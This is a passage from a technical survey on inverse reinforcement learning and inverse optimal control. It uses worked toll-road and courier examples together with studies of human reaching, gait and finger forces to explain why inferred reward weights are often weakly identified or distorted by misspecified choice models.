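For the courier, the eigenvalues are 15.2 and 0.008. After 10,000 trips, the standard error is 0.003 in the strong direction and 0.11 in the weak one. The weak direction is close to the one that was unidentified before the coast road improved. Estimating it as precisely as the strong direction would take about 1,900 times as many trips. This difference is not visible when error is measured in the Hessian norm. After 5,000 trips, the expected squared error in that norm is 2/5,000, or 0.0004. The squared distance between the courier who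 cares only about time and the one who cares only about distance is 0.00035, so an estimate with a typical error can still fit the wrong courier's weights.

Chance worsens the problem for the method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study, because variation that comes from traffic rather than the driver's choices raises d⋆ without adding any information about her preferences. They show that d⋆ can't exceed B²/λ, but this limit is large when λ is small. They expect maximum likelihood could avoid the penalty, but with uncertain outcomes it is generally a non-convex problem, so a search may not find the best weights. If the model is wrong, the upper bound on the error still holds, but the error is then the distance to the best-fitting weights in the model.

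### Fitting costs to human movement

Researchers who study human movement face all these difficulties. They call the problem *inverse optimal control*, and they usually assume that a person moves to minimise a weighted sum of costs, such as jerk, joint torque and energy. A cost is a negative reward. Most of their methods treat the person as optimal and attribute any difference between the observed and predicted movement to noise.

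A perfectly optimal choice among a few routes gives only inequalities, but a movement can vary continuously, and that gives equations. Write the whole trajectory as a list of numbers y, with costs φⱼ(y) and constraints hₖ(y) = 0, such as the hand ending at the target. At a minimum, no small change that respects the constraints can lower the cost. This requires

Σⱼ wⱼ∇φⱼ(y) + Σₖ νₖ∇hₖ(y) = 0

for some numbers νₖ, called multipliers. Together with the constraints, this is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) condition, here for problems without inequality constraints. It suggests a quick way to find the weights. Put the measured movement in for y, make the weights sum to 1, and choose the weights and multipliers that bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible. Since the unknowns enter linearly, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the computer never has to generate a movement.

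The slower alternative is the *bilevel* method, in which an inner step computes the best movement for some trial weights and an outer step adjusts the weights until this movement resembles the measured one. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, explain that the KKT method became popular because it was much faster, but that its users rarely put the fitted weights back into the model to check whether they reproduced the movement.

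The KKT method is fragile partly because it differentiates the data. Suppose a camera measures a joint angle every hundredth of a second with an error of 0.1 degrees. Without filtering, the acceleration computed from these angles has an error of about 2,400 degrees per second squared, while the peak acceleration of a smooth 90-degree rotation lasting 1.2 seconds is only about 360. Computing jerk requires another derivative, which amplifies the error further.

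The other problem is correlation between the costs. The gradients in the KKT condition can be stacked as the columns of a matrix, whose singular values measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. For a perfectly optimal movement, some weighted combination of the columns is exactly zero, so the smallest singular value is zero and the corresponding singular vector contains the weights. If two costs have nearly the same gradients, the second-smallest singular value is almost zero as well. A little noise can then change the solution to a quite different mixture of the two costs.

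In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022) used the singular values of matrices to judge how reliable inverse optimal control solutions are. They simulated movements from known weights and examined these matrices under different noise levels, models and experimental conditions. According to Bečanović and colleagues, Colombel and colleagues' simulations of a two-joint arm showed large errors in both the weights and the movement at a noise level of just 0.1 degrees.

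Collecting more movements does not necessarily remove the error in the estimated weights, because the noise is in the matrix that multiplies them. The same problem occurs in regression with a noisy explanatory variable. If half of that variable's measured variance is noise, the simplest regression estimates a slope half the true size, however many observations there are. In *Inverse optimal control as an errors-in-variables problem*, Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024) designed a KKT method that allows for such errors. They proved that its estimates converge to the true values for linear systems with quadratic costs, linear inequality constraints and noise that averages zero. The proof does not cover reaching, because a human arm is not a linear system.

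Bečanović and colleagues instead applied the KKT condition to a clean, model-generated movement and chose the weights that brought this movement closest to the noisy data. They tested the method on a simulated arm with two one-metre segments that made a 1.2-second reach. The five costs were joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They generated one movement from known weights, added noise at 11 levels from 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint, and fitted the weights for every combination of levels.

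The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise, with a median of about 2.4 degrees. The weights were close to the true ones at most noise levels, but at some levels they were wrong while the movement was still right. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated costs such as joint velocity and joint jerk. The method took 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.2 seconds for the bilevel version. It solves the speed problem and much of the noise problem, but it can't separate two costs that favour almost the same movement.

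### A uniqueness theorem for additive costs

The list of costs may be wrong, and data from some tasks can't determine the shape of a cost function. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011), in *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems*, give the example of a person who presses down with four fingers to produce a required total force. If each finger always supplies the same share of the total, minimising a suitably weighted sum of squared forces fits the data perfectly, but so does minimising a suitably weighted sum of cubed forces or any of infinitely many other functions.

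The functions do make different predictions for other tasks. Suppose four fingers, spaced 2 cm apart, produce a total of 20 newtons by pressing with 5 newtons each. If the person must also produce a turning moment of 20 newton-centimetres about the middle of the hand, with the same total force, minimizing the sum of squared forces predicts finger forces of 2, 4, 6 and 8 newtons, while minimizing the sum of cubed forces predicts 1.5, 4.6, 6.3 and 7.6.

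Terekhov and Zatsiorsky use a theorem that they and colleagues had proved in 2010. It concerns costs of the form J(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), where x might be the four finger forces, under k linear constraints Cx = b. Suppose two nonlinear cost functions both satisfy the conditions for a minimum at every observed solution. The theorem says that they are the same, apart from the exceptions below, under four conditions:

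1. Both functions are additive, meaning that each variable contributes its own separate term.
2. The observed solutions form a smooth k-dimensional surface, so the experimenter has to vary all the required values in b independently.
3. There are at least two constraints.
4. The constraints don't split the variables into groups that could be solved separately.

A pressing task that specifies only the total force fails the third condition. Specifying the moment as well satisfies it, provided the experimenter varies the force and the moment separately.

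Even then, the two functions can differ as follows:

J₁(x) = r·J₂(x) + q·Cx + constant.

The scale r and the constant are free, as usual. The vector q adds k more free numbers because the task fixes Cx. When the task fixes total force, a person who dislikes total force presses exactly like one who doesn't, just as the runner's total distance was always 10 km whatever the weight on progress. Enough trials with different constraints can determine q. The result also covers only the range of forces that the person produced.

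The theorem assumes perfect data on infinitely many tasks, but it is still a useful guide. On simulated data that met the conditions, Terekhov and Zatsiorsky found that two quite different families of basis functions gave nearly the same cost function. When the data violated a condition, the method could give a wrong answer. *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* describes applying the method to people producing force and moment with four fingers, where the computed costs predicted performance better than the traditional ones. The theorem doesn't cover arm movements, because their equations of motion are nonlinear and mix the joints.

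### Simulated walking and real gait

In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021), Rebula, Schaal and colleagues examined how far fitted costs for walking can be trusted. They simulated a walker with a torso and two jointed legs that minimised a known mixture of knee torque, hip torque and the rate of change of torque. With perfect data and the correct model, they recovered the weights from a single step with an average error below 1 percent.

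They then tested four flaws separately: noise equal to 5 percent of each signal, legs that were 10 percent too heavy in the model, a model speed that was 10 percent too high, and three extra costs that the walker did not have, for torso angle, step length and foot height. Noise caused the largest error in the movement but the smallest in the weights, perhaps because the algorithm's first step smooths the data by finding movements that the model can physically perform. The extra costs caused the largest error in the weights, but the error in the movement was about ten times smaller than with the other three flaws.

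Most of this damage occurred when the three true costs had equal weights. The algorithm passed close to the correct weights during its search, but then selected others that fitted the step slightly better and put substantial weight on torso angle and foot height. If two people's fitted weights differed in this way, a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that they prefer to walk differently. Rebula and colleagues add that some costs are hard to separate for physical reasons. Force is proportional to acceleration, so penalizing changes in force is nearly the same as penalizing jerk.

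In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) studied two men, aged 79 and 62, with weakness on the right side after a stroke. Many combinations of muscle forces can produce the same joint torques, so they looked for the weighted sum of 15 cost functions that best explained how each man's muscles shared the work. They fitted separate weights to each leg, using ten gait cycles and 34 or 35 muscles. Then they applied one man's weights to the corresponding leg of the other.

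| Leg | Largest fitted weights | Error with own weights | Error with the other man's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man, unaffected | Peak activation 0.94 | 178 N | 184 N |
| Second man, unaffected | Average (RMS) activation 0.47, muscle power 0.27 | 205 N | 216 N |
| First man, affected | Muscle power 0.56, average (RMS) activation 0.34 | 213 N | 283 N |
| Second man, affected | Muscle power 0.90 | 165 N | 257 N |

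For the unaffected legs, the two men's weights look completely different, but exchanging them raises the error by only 6 and 11 newtons. Most of the apparent difference is therefore in directions that hardly affect the predicted forces. For the affected legs, the main cost function is the same in both men, yet exchanging the weights raises the error by 70 and 92 newtons. The second man's weights predicted the forces in the first man's affected leg less accurately than 13 of the 15 cost functions did individually.

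The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much a cost explains. Muscle power has the largest weight in the first man's affected leg, but used alone it tied for the worst fit of the 15 costs. Peak activation has a weight of 0.94 in his unaffected leg, but used alone it gave an error of 214 newtons. Adding the other costs, with a combined weight of 0.06, reduced the error to 178 newtons, probably because peak activation depends only on the most active muscle and leaves the others loosely determined.

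The large errors after exchanging the affected legs' weights are better evidence of a real difference than the weights themselves, but the difference need not be in preference. Bečanović and colleagues note that the fitted costs may also reflect the structure of the body and the demands of the task. Nobody can measure all these muscle forces directly, so the "observed" forces came from a model driven by the muscles' electrical activity. Overfitting may also explain some of the gap in error, since each leg's weights were fitted to all ten of its recorded cycles. Fitting them to five cycles and testing them on the other five would show how much one man's weights vary between sets of steps.

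### Reaching with changing weights

Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) collected a widely used dataset on reaching for *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*. Seated people pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures and could touch it at any height. A combination of mechanical energy and joint smoothness fitted their movements better than any single cost or other combination the researchers tried.

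Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed data from two of these people with seven costs, and let the weights change during the movement. They fitted weights for each posture to ten of one person's trials, then predicted that person's other ten trials and all 20 of the second person's. The average errors in the joint angles were:

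| Sections of the movement | Weights per posture | Training trials | Same person, new trials | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 42 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 56 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

With six sections, the weights learned from the first person predicted the second person's trials about as well as new trials by the first, so these data give little reason to think that the two people had different costs. Using eight sections instead improved the predictions for the first person but made them slightly worse for the second. The additional weights probably captured the first person's habits or chance variation in the trials.

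Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to 15 people. Averaged over the five postures, the error was 9.7 degrees with separate weights for every person and posture, 12.5 degrees with one set per person, and also 12.5 degrees with a single set for everyone. The fixed weights from the older approach gave 15.7 degrees. (The paper's summary figure for the shared weights is 11.2 degrees, but this doesn't match its results for the individual postures.)

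Personal weights therefore brought no gain over shared ones. This could mean that people weigh the costs similarly when they reach. But each person's weights came from only five movements, while the shared weights came from 75, so noise could also have hidden real differences between people. Neither explanation easily accounts for the improvement from fitting each posture separately. If the weights describe what a person cares about, they should not depend on where the arm starts. Either the seven costs leave something out or the extra weights are fitting noise.

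Both reanalyses found that joint acceleration was the main cost and that energy mattered little, which contradicts the 2011 result. In the 2026 paper, Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the role of energy may not be identifiable. They argue that when errors are as large as those the 2011 weights produce, many combinations of costs will fit about equally badly.

The same argument counts against their conclusion about acceleration. An error of 12.5 degrees is still large. Their weights can also change every two samples, so one recorded movement supplies four joint angles for every seven weights. They also fit joint velocities, but these are derivatives of the same angles. The costs overlap as well, since one penalises squared joint velocity and another penalises the same velocities weighted by the arm's inertia. The finding that acceleration matters would be more convincing if removing it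 and refitting all the other weights made the predictions much worse.

### Checking an estimate

The quickest check for weak identification, before anyone interprets the weights, is to look at the singular values of the feature differences or the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The features need to be on a common scale first, because changing kilometres to metres changes the eigenvalues without adding any information about the weights. After scaling, the courier's two eigenvalues are 1.9985 and 0.0015. The small eigenvalue means that the data barely constrain a change that raises the weight on time and lowers the weight on distance. Noise in measured movements can turn a singular value of exactly zero into a small positive number, so a singular value no larger than noise would produce should count as zero.

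The *profile likelihood* of a weight is the best log-likelihood achievable at each value of that weight when all the other weights are refitted. Values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95 percent interval. For a courier who cares only about time, fixing the weight per minute at zero and refitting the weight on distance lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.7 after 10,000 trips. The interval therefore still includes zero, which would mean the courier doesn't care about time at all. Keeping the weight on distance at its original fitted value would make the interval far too narrow.

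Refitting the model to resampled data also reveals weakly identified weights, without formulas. Researchers draw whole trips or movements at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original dataset, then refit the weights, and repeat this a few hundred times. Drawing single moments instead would treat neighbouring points of one movement as independent. If the weights vary widely across refits but the predictions barely change, the weights are weakly identified. A difference between two people's weights deserves attention only if it is clearly larger than the variation within each person. Researchers should also vary the starting weights of the search, because an algorithm that always starts from the same place may always stop at the same point among weights that fit equally well, which makes unidentified weights look very precise.

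Finally, researchers can simulate people with known weights, using the same tasks, number of trials and noise as in the experiment, and see whether their method recovers those weights. Several sets of weights are worth trying, since the extra costs in the walking simulations were most harmful when the true costs were equal. The simulation should also include costs that the simulated person ignores and a slightly wrong model of the body. The time-only model of the toll driver would still pass all four checks, because its one weight has a tiny standard error and the method would recover it perfectly from simulated drivers who ignore tolls.

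## Separating preferences from assumptions about how people choose

Simulations can test a method only on drivers who follow the choice rule that the researcher programmed. If real people choose differently, the estimated weights can be wrong even when they are unique and precise and the model includes every feature that matters.

Suppose a toll road is 10 minutes faster than the free road. A camera reads each number plate, and the €4 bill arrives a month later. A soft-optimal driver with a temperature of 1 takes the toll road on 62 percent of trips, and her choices elsewhere show that her weight per minute is −0.1. The log ratio of her choices is 0.5. Saving 10 minutes contributes 1, so the bill must contribute −0.5. If w is her weight per euro and d is the factor by which she discounts costs a month away, then

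1 + 4dw = 0.5,

so dw = −0.125. Perhaps she doesn't discount at all (d = 1) and has a low weight of −0.125 per euro. Or perhaps she halves the importance of anything a month away (d = 0.5) and has a weight of −0.25. An hour of her time is worth €48 in one case and €24 in the other. If the operator replaces the cameras with booths where drivers pay at once, the patient driver will still take the toll road on 62 percent of trips, but the impatient driver will take it on only 50 percent.

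If a euro paid at a booth bothers the driver exactly as much as a euro on a bill, her trips past the booths would show whether she is impatient. But a patient driver who especially dislikes paying at booths could behave just like an impatient one.

### Any reward fits some planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) turns this problem into a general argument. It describes a person as a reward together with a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person chooses, including impatience, biases and limited foresight. The analyst sees only the policy, and the paper assumes for simplicity that the analyst knows it perfectly.

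"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first shows that every reward fits every policy if nothing is assumed about the planner, the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy. This is because, for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, since such a planner can reproduce their behaviour there too.

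The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. For a driver who always takes the toll road, three very simple explanations are:

- She wants nothing (the reward is always 0), and her planner takes the toll road whatever the reward is.
- She gets a reward of 1 for taking the toll road and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
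- She gets a reward of −1 for taking the toll road and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be combined to produce it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each explanation in the list adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the sign of the correct reward and having the planner reverse it back also gives the same policy and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

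The last step of the argument is that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to include the size of each human bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include such details. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake. People disagree about this and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

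Armstrong and Mindermann offer this step as a conjecture, since they have no formal definition of "reasonable". Their argument against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the tie between a reward and its opposite is enough to support it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that program length is the wrong measure of simplicity. For example, the driver who is rewarded for whatever she does is slow to simulate, because the planner has to check the policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as the policy, so penalising slow programs doesn't exclude it. Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three explanations, but it doesn't exclude dividing the possible situations into two groups and using a different one of the three in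 each group.

A better objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One of them, built into the softmax formula, is that people take better actions more often. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that formula too strict because it leaves out systematic biases, but they hope that some weaker set of assumptions would be enough to infer preferences from data.

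Psychology might supply such assumptions, since human errors have a known structure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for risk sensitivity or for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. They report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many psychological models and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Learning the planner from data has proved harder, and a 2019 attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

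Models of human bias also depend on assumptions about the reward. Psychologists call the effect of social security numbers on what people will pay for wine a bias because they assume, reasonably, that the digits don't make the wine more enjoyable. Another approach treats biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

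Evidence other than behaviour could also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out that he probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. These explanations give her exactly opposite rewards, but they also involve different calculations. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

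This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent. A variable called "probability of winning" might stand for something else, and a human brain has no labels. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, which in practice would probably tell us what she wants. But we would still be assuming that she acts to get what she wants.

### What hand-selected features can rule out

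A short list of features excludes many of the strange explanations. If the reward can depend only on minutes and euros, it usually can't be 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for everything else, because some roads she avoids will be similar in both to roads she takes. With these features, a planner can therefore fail to fit her choices.

Hand-selected features can't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because all the weights can be set to zero. They also can't determine the sign of the weights, because a list of features that can express a reward can also express the opposite reward. A driver with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.25 per euro makes the same single-step choices as one with weights of 0.1 and 0.25 whose temperature is −1, meaning that he takes worse actions more often. A researcher can reasonably require the weight on minutes to be negative, but that is a normative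 assumption.

Features can't determine how much someone discounts the future either. The reward function of the driver with the monthly bill has only two features, both of which matter to her, but an analyst who wrongly assumes she doesn't discount will infer half the true weight per euro.

### Harmless and harmful errors in the choice model

Some wrong assumptions about how people choose do not harm the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an analyst who assumes one choice rule while the person follows another, and who finds a reward that exactly reproduces the person's policy under the assumed rule. They ask whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

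Getting the temperature wrong is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. For the soft-optimal model, there is a proof that no other error is harmless by the stricter standard. No error is harmless for the perfectly optimal model, even by the weaker standard.

The model most robust to wrong assumptions about how people choose applies a softmax to the optimal Q-function, as "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007) did. The reward it infers has the same optimal policies as the person's true reward as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities.

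That guarantee doesn't extend to the weights. Suppose a driver takes the faster of two roads on 73 percent of trips, however much time it saves. At a junction where it saves 5 minutes, the softmax formula gives a weight of −0.2 per minute, and at a junction where it saves 20 minutes, it gives −0.05. Both weights correctly imply that the faster road is better, but the first implies that she minds each minute four times as much. The theorem allows the reward to take any value in each situation, whereas a model with a single weight per minute has to use the same weight at both junctions. With several features, the fitted weights could even rank some roads wrongly.

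A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to the wrong optimal policies under all of these models. In 2023, Skalse and Abate left open whether small errors in either would have only small effects. To answer that, they needed a measure of the distance between two rewards.

Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Doubling a reward changes every number but no preference, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but prefer opposite things. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore standardise the rewards first, using a measure called STARC:

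1. Consider every reward that differs from the original only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Choose the one whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length, so that it has length 1 (unless it is zero).
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward does little harm according to the other. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly at right angles, but by their formula a right angle gives about 0.71.)

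"Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification" proves that if the analyst's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two people can drive straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and both have a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Their rewards are the same, except that one of them gets an extra 90 on arriving at the café and loses 100 on leaving it. From home, these two changes add up to 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so both people behave identically, and an analyst who assumes a factor of 0.91 has to infer the same reward for both. But with that factor, the changes add up to 90 − 91 = −1. If they were 9,000 and 10,000 instead, the two people would still behave identically, but the total under the analyst's factor would be −100.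 Because this gap can be made as large as we like without changing behaviour, the inferred reward can't always be close to both true rewards.

The same holds for any error in the assumed transitions. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where someone who tries to move right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the analyst wrongly assumes that moves always go as intended, only the reward for moving straight right counts, so trying to move right looks good under the first reward and bad under the second.

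These are worst cases that rely on rewards a few features often can't express. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of them, provided the true reward satisfies the restriction. In the monthly bill example, assuming a discount factor of 0.55 instead of 0.5 changes the weight per euro only from −0.25 to −0.23. But the runner's progress feature is almost pure potential shaping, and its weight rose tenfold when the assumed discount factor went from 0.9 to 0.99. A researcher can check for features this sensitive by refitting the model with several plausible discount factors.

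A reward that depends only on the state and the action also rules out the grid example, since it can't differ between diagonal and straight moves. Wrong transitions can still distort the weights. If the ring-road commuter, whose €2 toll saves her 5 minutes on average, took her two routes equally often, a euro would be worth 2.5 minutes to her. But the 5-minute average holds only if the ring road jams on one morning in five. If it actually jams on three mornings in ten, the toll saves only 2.5 minutes on average, and a euro is worth 1.25 minutes.

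Skalse and Abate also prove that under any continuous choice rule, including the softmax formula, small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For example, someone who slightly prefers one road and someone who slightly prefers the other will both take each road about half the time. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour.

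All these results assume that people discount by the same factor at every step. Real people may discount hyperbolically, which is hard to detect from a few choices. If the impatient driver's bill came after two months instead of one, she would take the toll road on 68 percent of trips if she discounted exponentially and gave the bill a quarter of its full importance, and on 66 percent if she discounted hyperbolically and gave it a third. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about such a person's reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

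### Options that people don't consider

An analyst also has to assume which options the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Under the softmax model, an option that someone never takes must have a very low value, so an analyst who wrongly assumes the person considered it will mistake not noticing it for disliking it.

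Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong assumptions about a human's options in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. The reward was a weighted sum of contact with lava, reaching a goal and a constant for each step. The robot knew the weight on the goal and had to infer the other two from one demonstration. The simulated human gave the best demonstration from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers then compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved if it had known the human's real options. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error.

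| Options the robot assumed | Did the human have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the human's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the human's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the human's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the human's options and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the human's options and others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because the error often didn't change what the robot did. The top two rows mirror each other because swapping the human's and the robot's sets turns one kind of error into the other. The bottom row is much worse than the rest, with a loss of 24.7 in one trial. There, the human's best available path could be the worst in the robot's set, for example the longest one with the most lava. The robot then inferred that the human liked long paths and lava, when the human actually disliked both.

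Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, to make this reversal less likely. That seems sensible, but it doesn't prevent the more ordinary error of inferring that a human rejected an option they never considered. In another grid, they simulated a human who considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot's assumed options also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the human had rejected this path, and the resulting loss was 0.666. The robot in the peanut example also assumed too many options.

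### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

People act on what they believe will happen, which may differ from what usually happens. The driver with the monthly bill might have a weight of −0.25 per euro and not discount at all, but believe that the camera misses half of all cars. She would then expect to pay €2 on average and would take the toll road on 62 percent of trips, like the other two drivers.

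In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust treat the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs as a single set of unknowns, and conclude that behaviour alone can't determine them. On the five-by-five grid with four actions, for example, the policy already supplied 25 fewer numbers than there were rewards to find. The discount factor adds one more unknown, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads add 2,400.

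Economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those beliefs from recorded outcomes, such as how often the camera misses a car. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and note that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without modelling them, make it implicitly. Many studies also assume a value for the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that data can identify the discount factor if people have rational expectations and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. Records of people with different planning horizons can also help identify it.

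Even when the beliefs and the discount factor are fixed, behaviour determines the rewards only up to potential shaping. One way to remove this ambiguity is to assume that the reward for one action is known in every state. For example, in a study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly even though its rewards and forecasts are wrong.

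Changing one part of the situation at a time gives better evidence. For the three toll-road drivers, the predicted shares of trips on the toll road are:

| Driver | Bill after a month | Payment at a booth | Bill after a month, once she learns that the camera never misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a low weight per euro | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Discounts steeply | 62% | 50% | 62% |
| Thinks the camera misses half of all cars | 62% | 50% | 50% |

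The booth distinguishes the driver with the low weight from the other two, and the information about the camera distinguishes those two from each other. This works only if the driver believes the information and neither change affects how much she minds paying.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer from the directions in which players served how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. They concluded that distorted beliefs led the players to serve less well than they could have.

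A player might also have accurate beliefs but be unable to work out the best strategy from them. Rawat and Rust note that there has been little research on telling these two explanations apart. Researchers could start by asking players how often they expect to win a point with each serve and comparing their answers with the results.

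## Choosing among weights that fit equally well

A researcher may have the right features and the right model of how people choose, and still find that many weight vectors fit the data equally well. If no more data is available, the researcher can pick one vector by some rule or keep them all.

The courier with three equally slow roads is a simple case. With a temperature of 1, the observed shares require 2w₁ + w₂ = −0.2, where w₁ is the weight per minute and w₂ the weight per kilometre. Every point on this line fits perfectly, but the points disagree about how often the courier would choose the new motorway (15 km in 10 minutes) over the bridge (10 km in 20 minutes):

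| Rule for picking a point | Weight per minute | Weight per km | Forecast for the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | −0.08 | −0.04 | 65% |
| The same rule, with distance in metres | 0.00 | −0.20 | 27% |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | −0.10 | 0 | 73% |
| Average of the points where neither weight is positive | −0.05 | −0.10 | 50% |

### Maximum margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted mobile robots to plan routes the way a human expert would. Their method looks for weights that make the expert's routes clearly better than the alternatives. It minimises

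½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ζᵢ^q

subject to, for each demonstrated route yᵢ,

w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over routes y of [w·f(y) + L(y)].

Here f(y) is the vector of feature totals on route y, and the loss L(y) measures how much y differs from the expert's route, for example by counting the places on y that the expert didn't visit. The expert's route must therefore beat very different routes by a larger margin than similar ones. The slack ζᵢ allows the expert's route to fall short of this margin, and C sets the penalty for doing so. The constants βᵢ adjust for the length of the route, and q is 1 or 2.

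The margin rules out the all-zero vector and sets the scale, and the method picks the shortest vector that meets the margin. Suppose a courier always takes the bridge, and the loss is 1 for either of the other routes. Without slack, the weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ −0.5, and the shortest such vector is (−0.2, −0.1). If the researcher records distance in metres, the shortest vector puts almost no weight on time and the equivalent of −0.5 per kilometre on distance. The motorway is better than the bridge under the first vector but worse under the second. Putting the features on a common scale would prevent the choice of units from changing the result, but it would not make the resulting ratio of weights any more likely to be the courier's.

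Ratliff and colleagues suggest better ways to use outside knowledge. The researcher can minimise the distance from w to a prior guess instead of to zero, or require one kind of terrain to have at least twice the cost of another. With a prior guess, the demonstrations change the weights only in directions that affect behaviour, so the guess stays unchanged in unidentified directions.

### Maximum entropy

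Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximum margin has trouble with imperfect people, because there may be no reward that makes their behaviour both optimal and much better than the alternatives. Their own method chooses a probability P(τ) for every trajectory τ. It maximises the entropy

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

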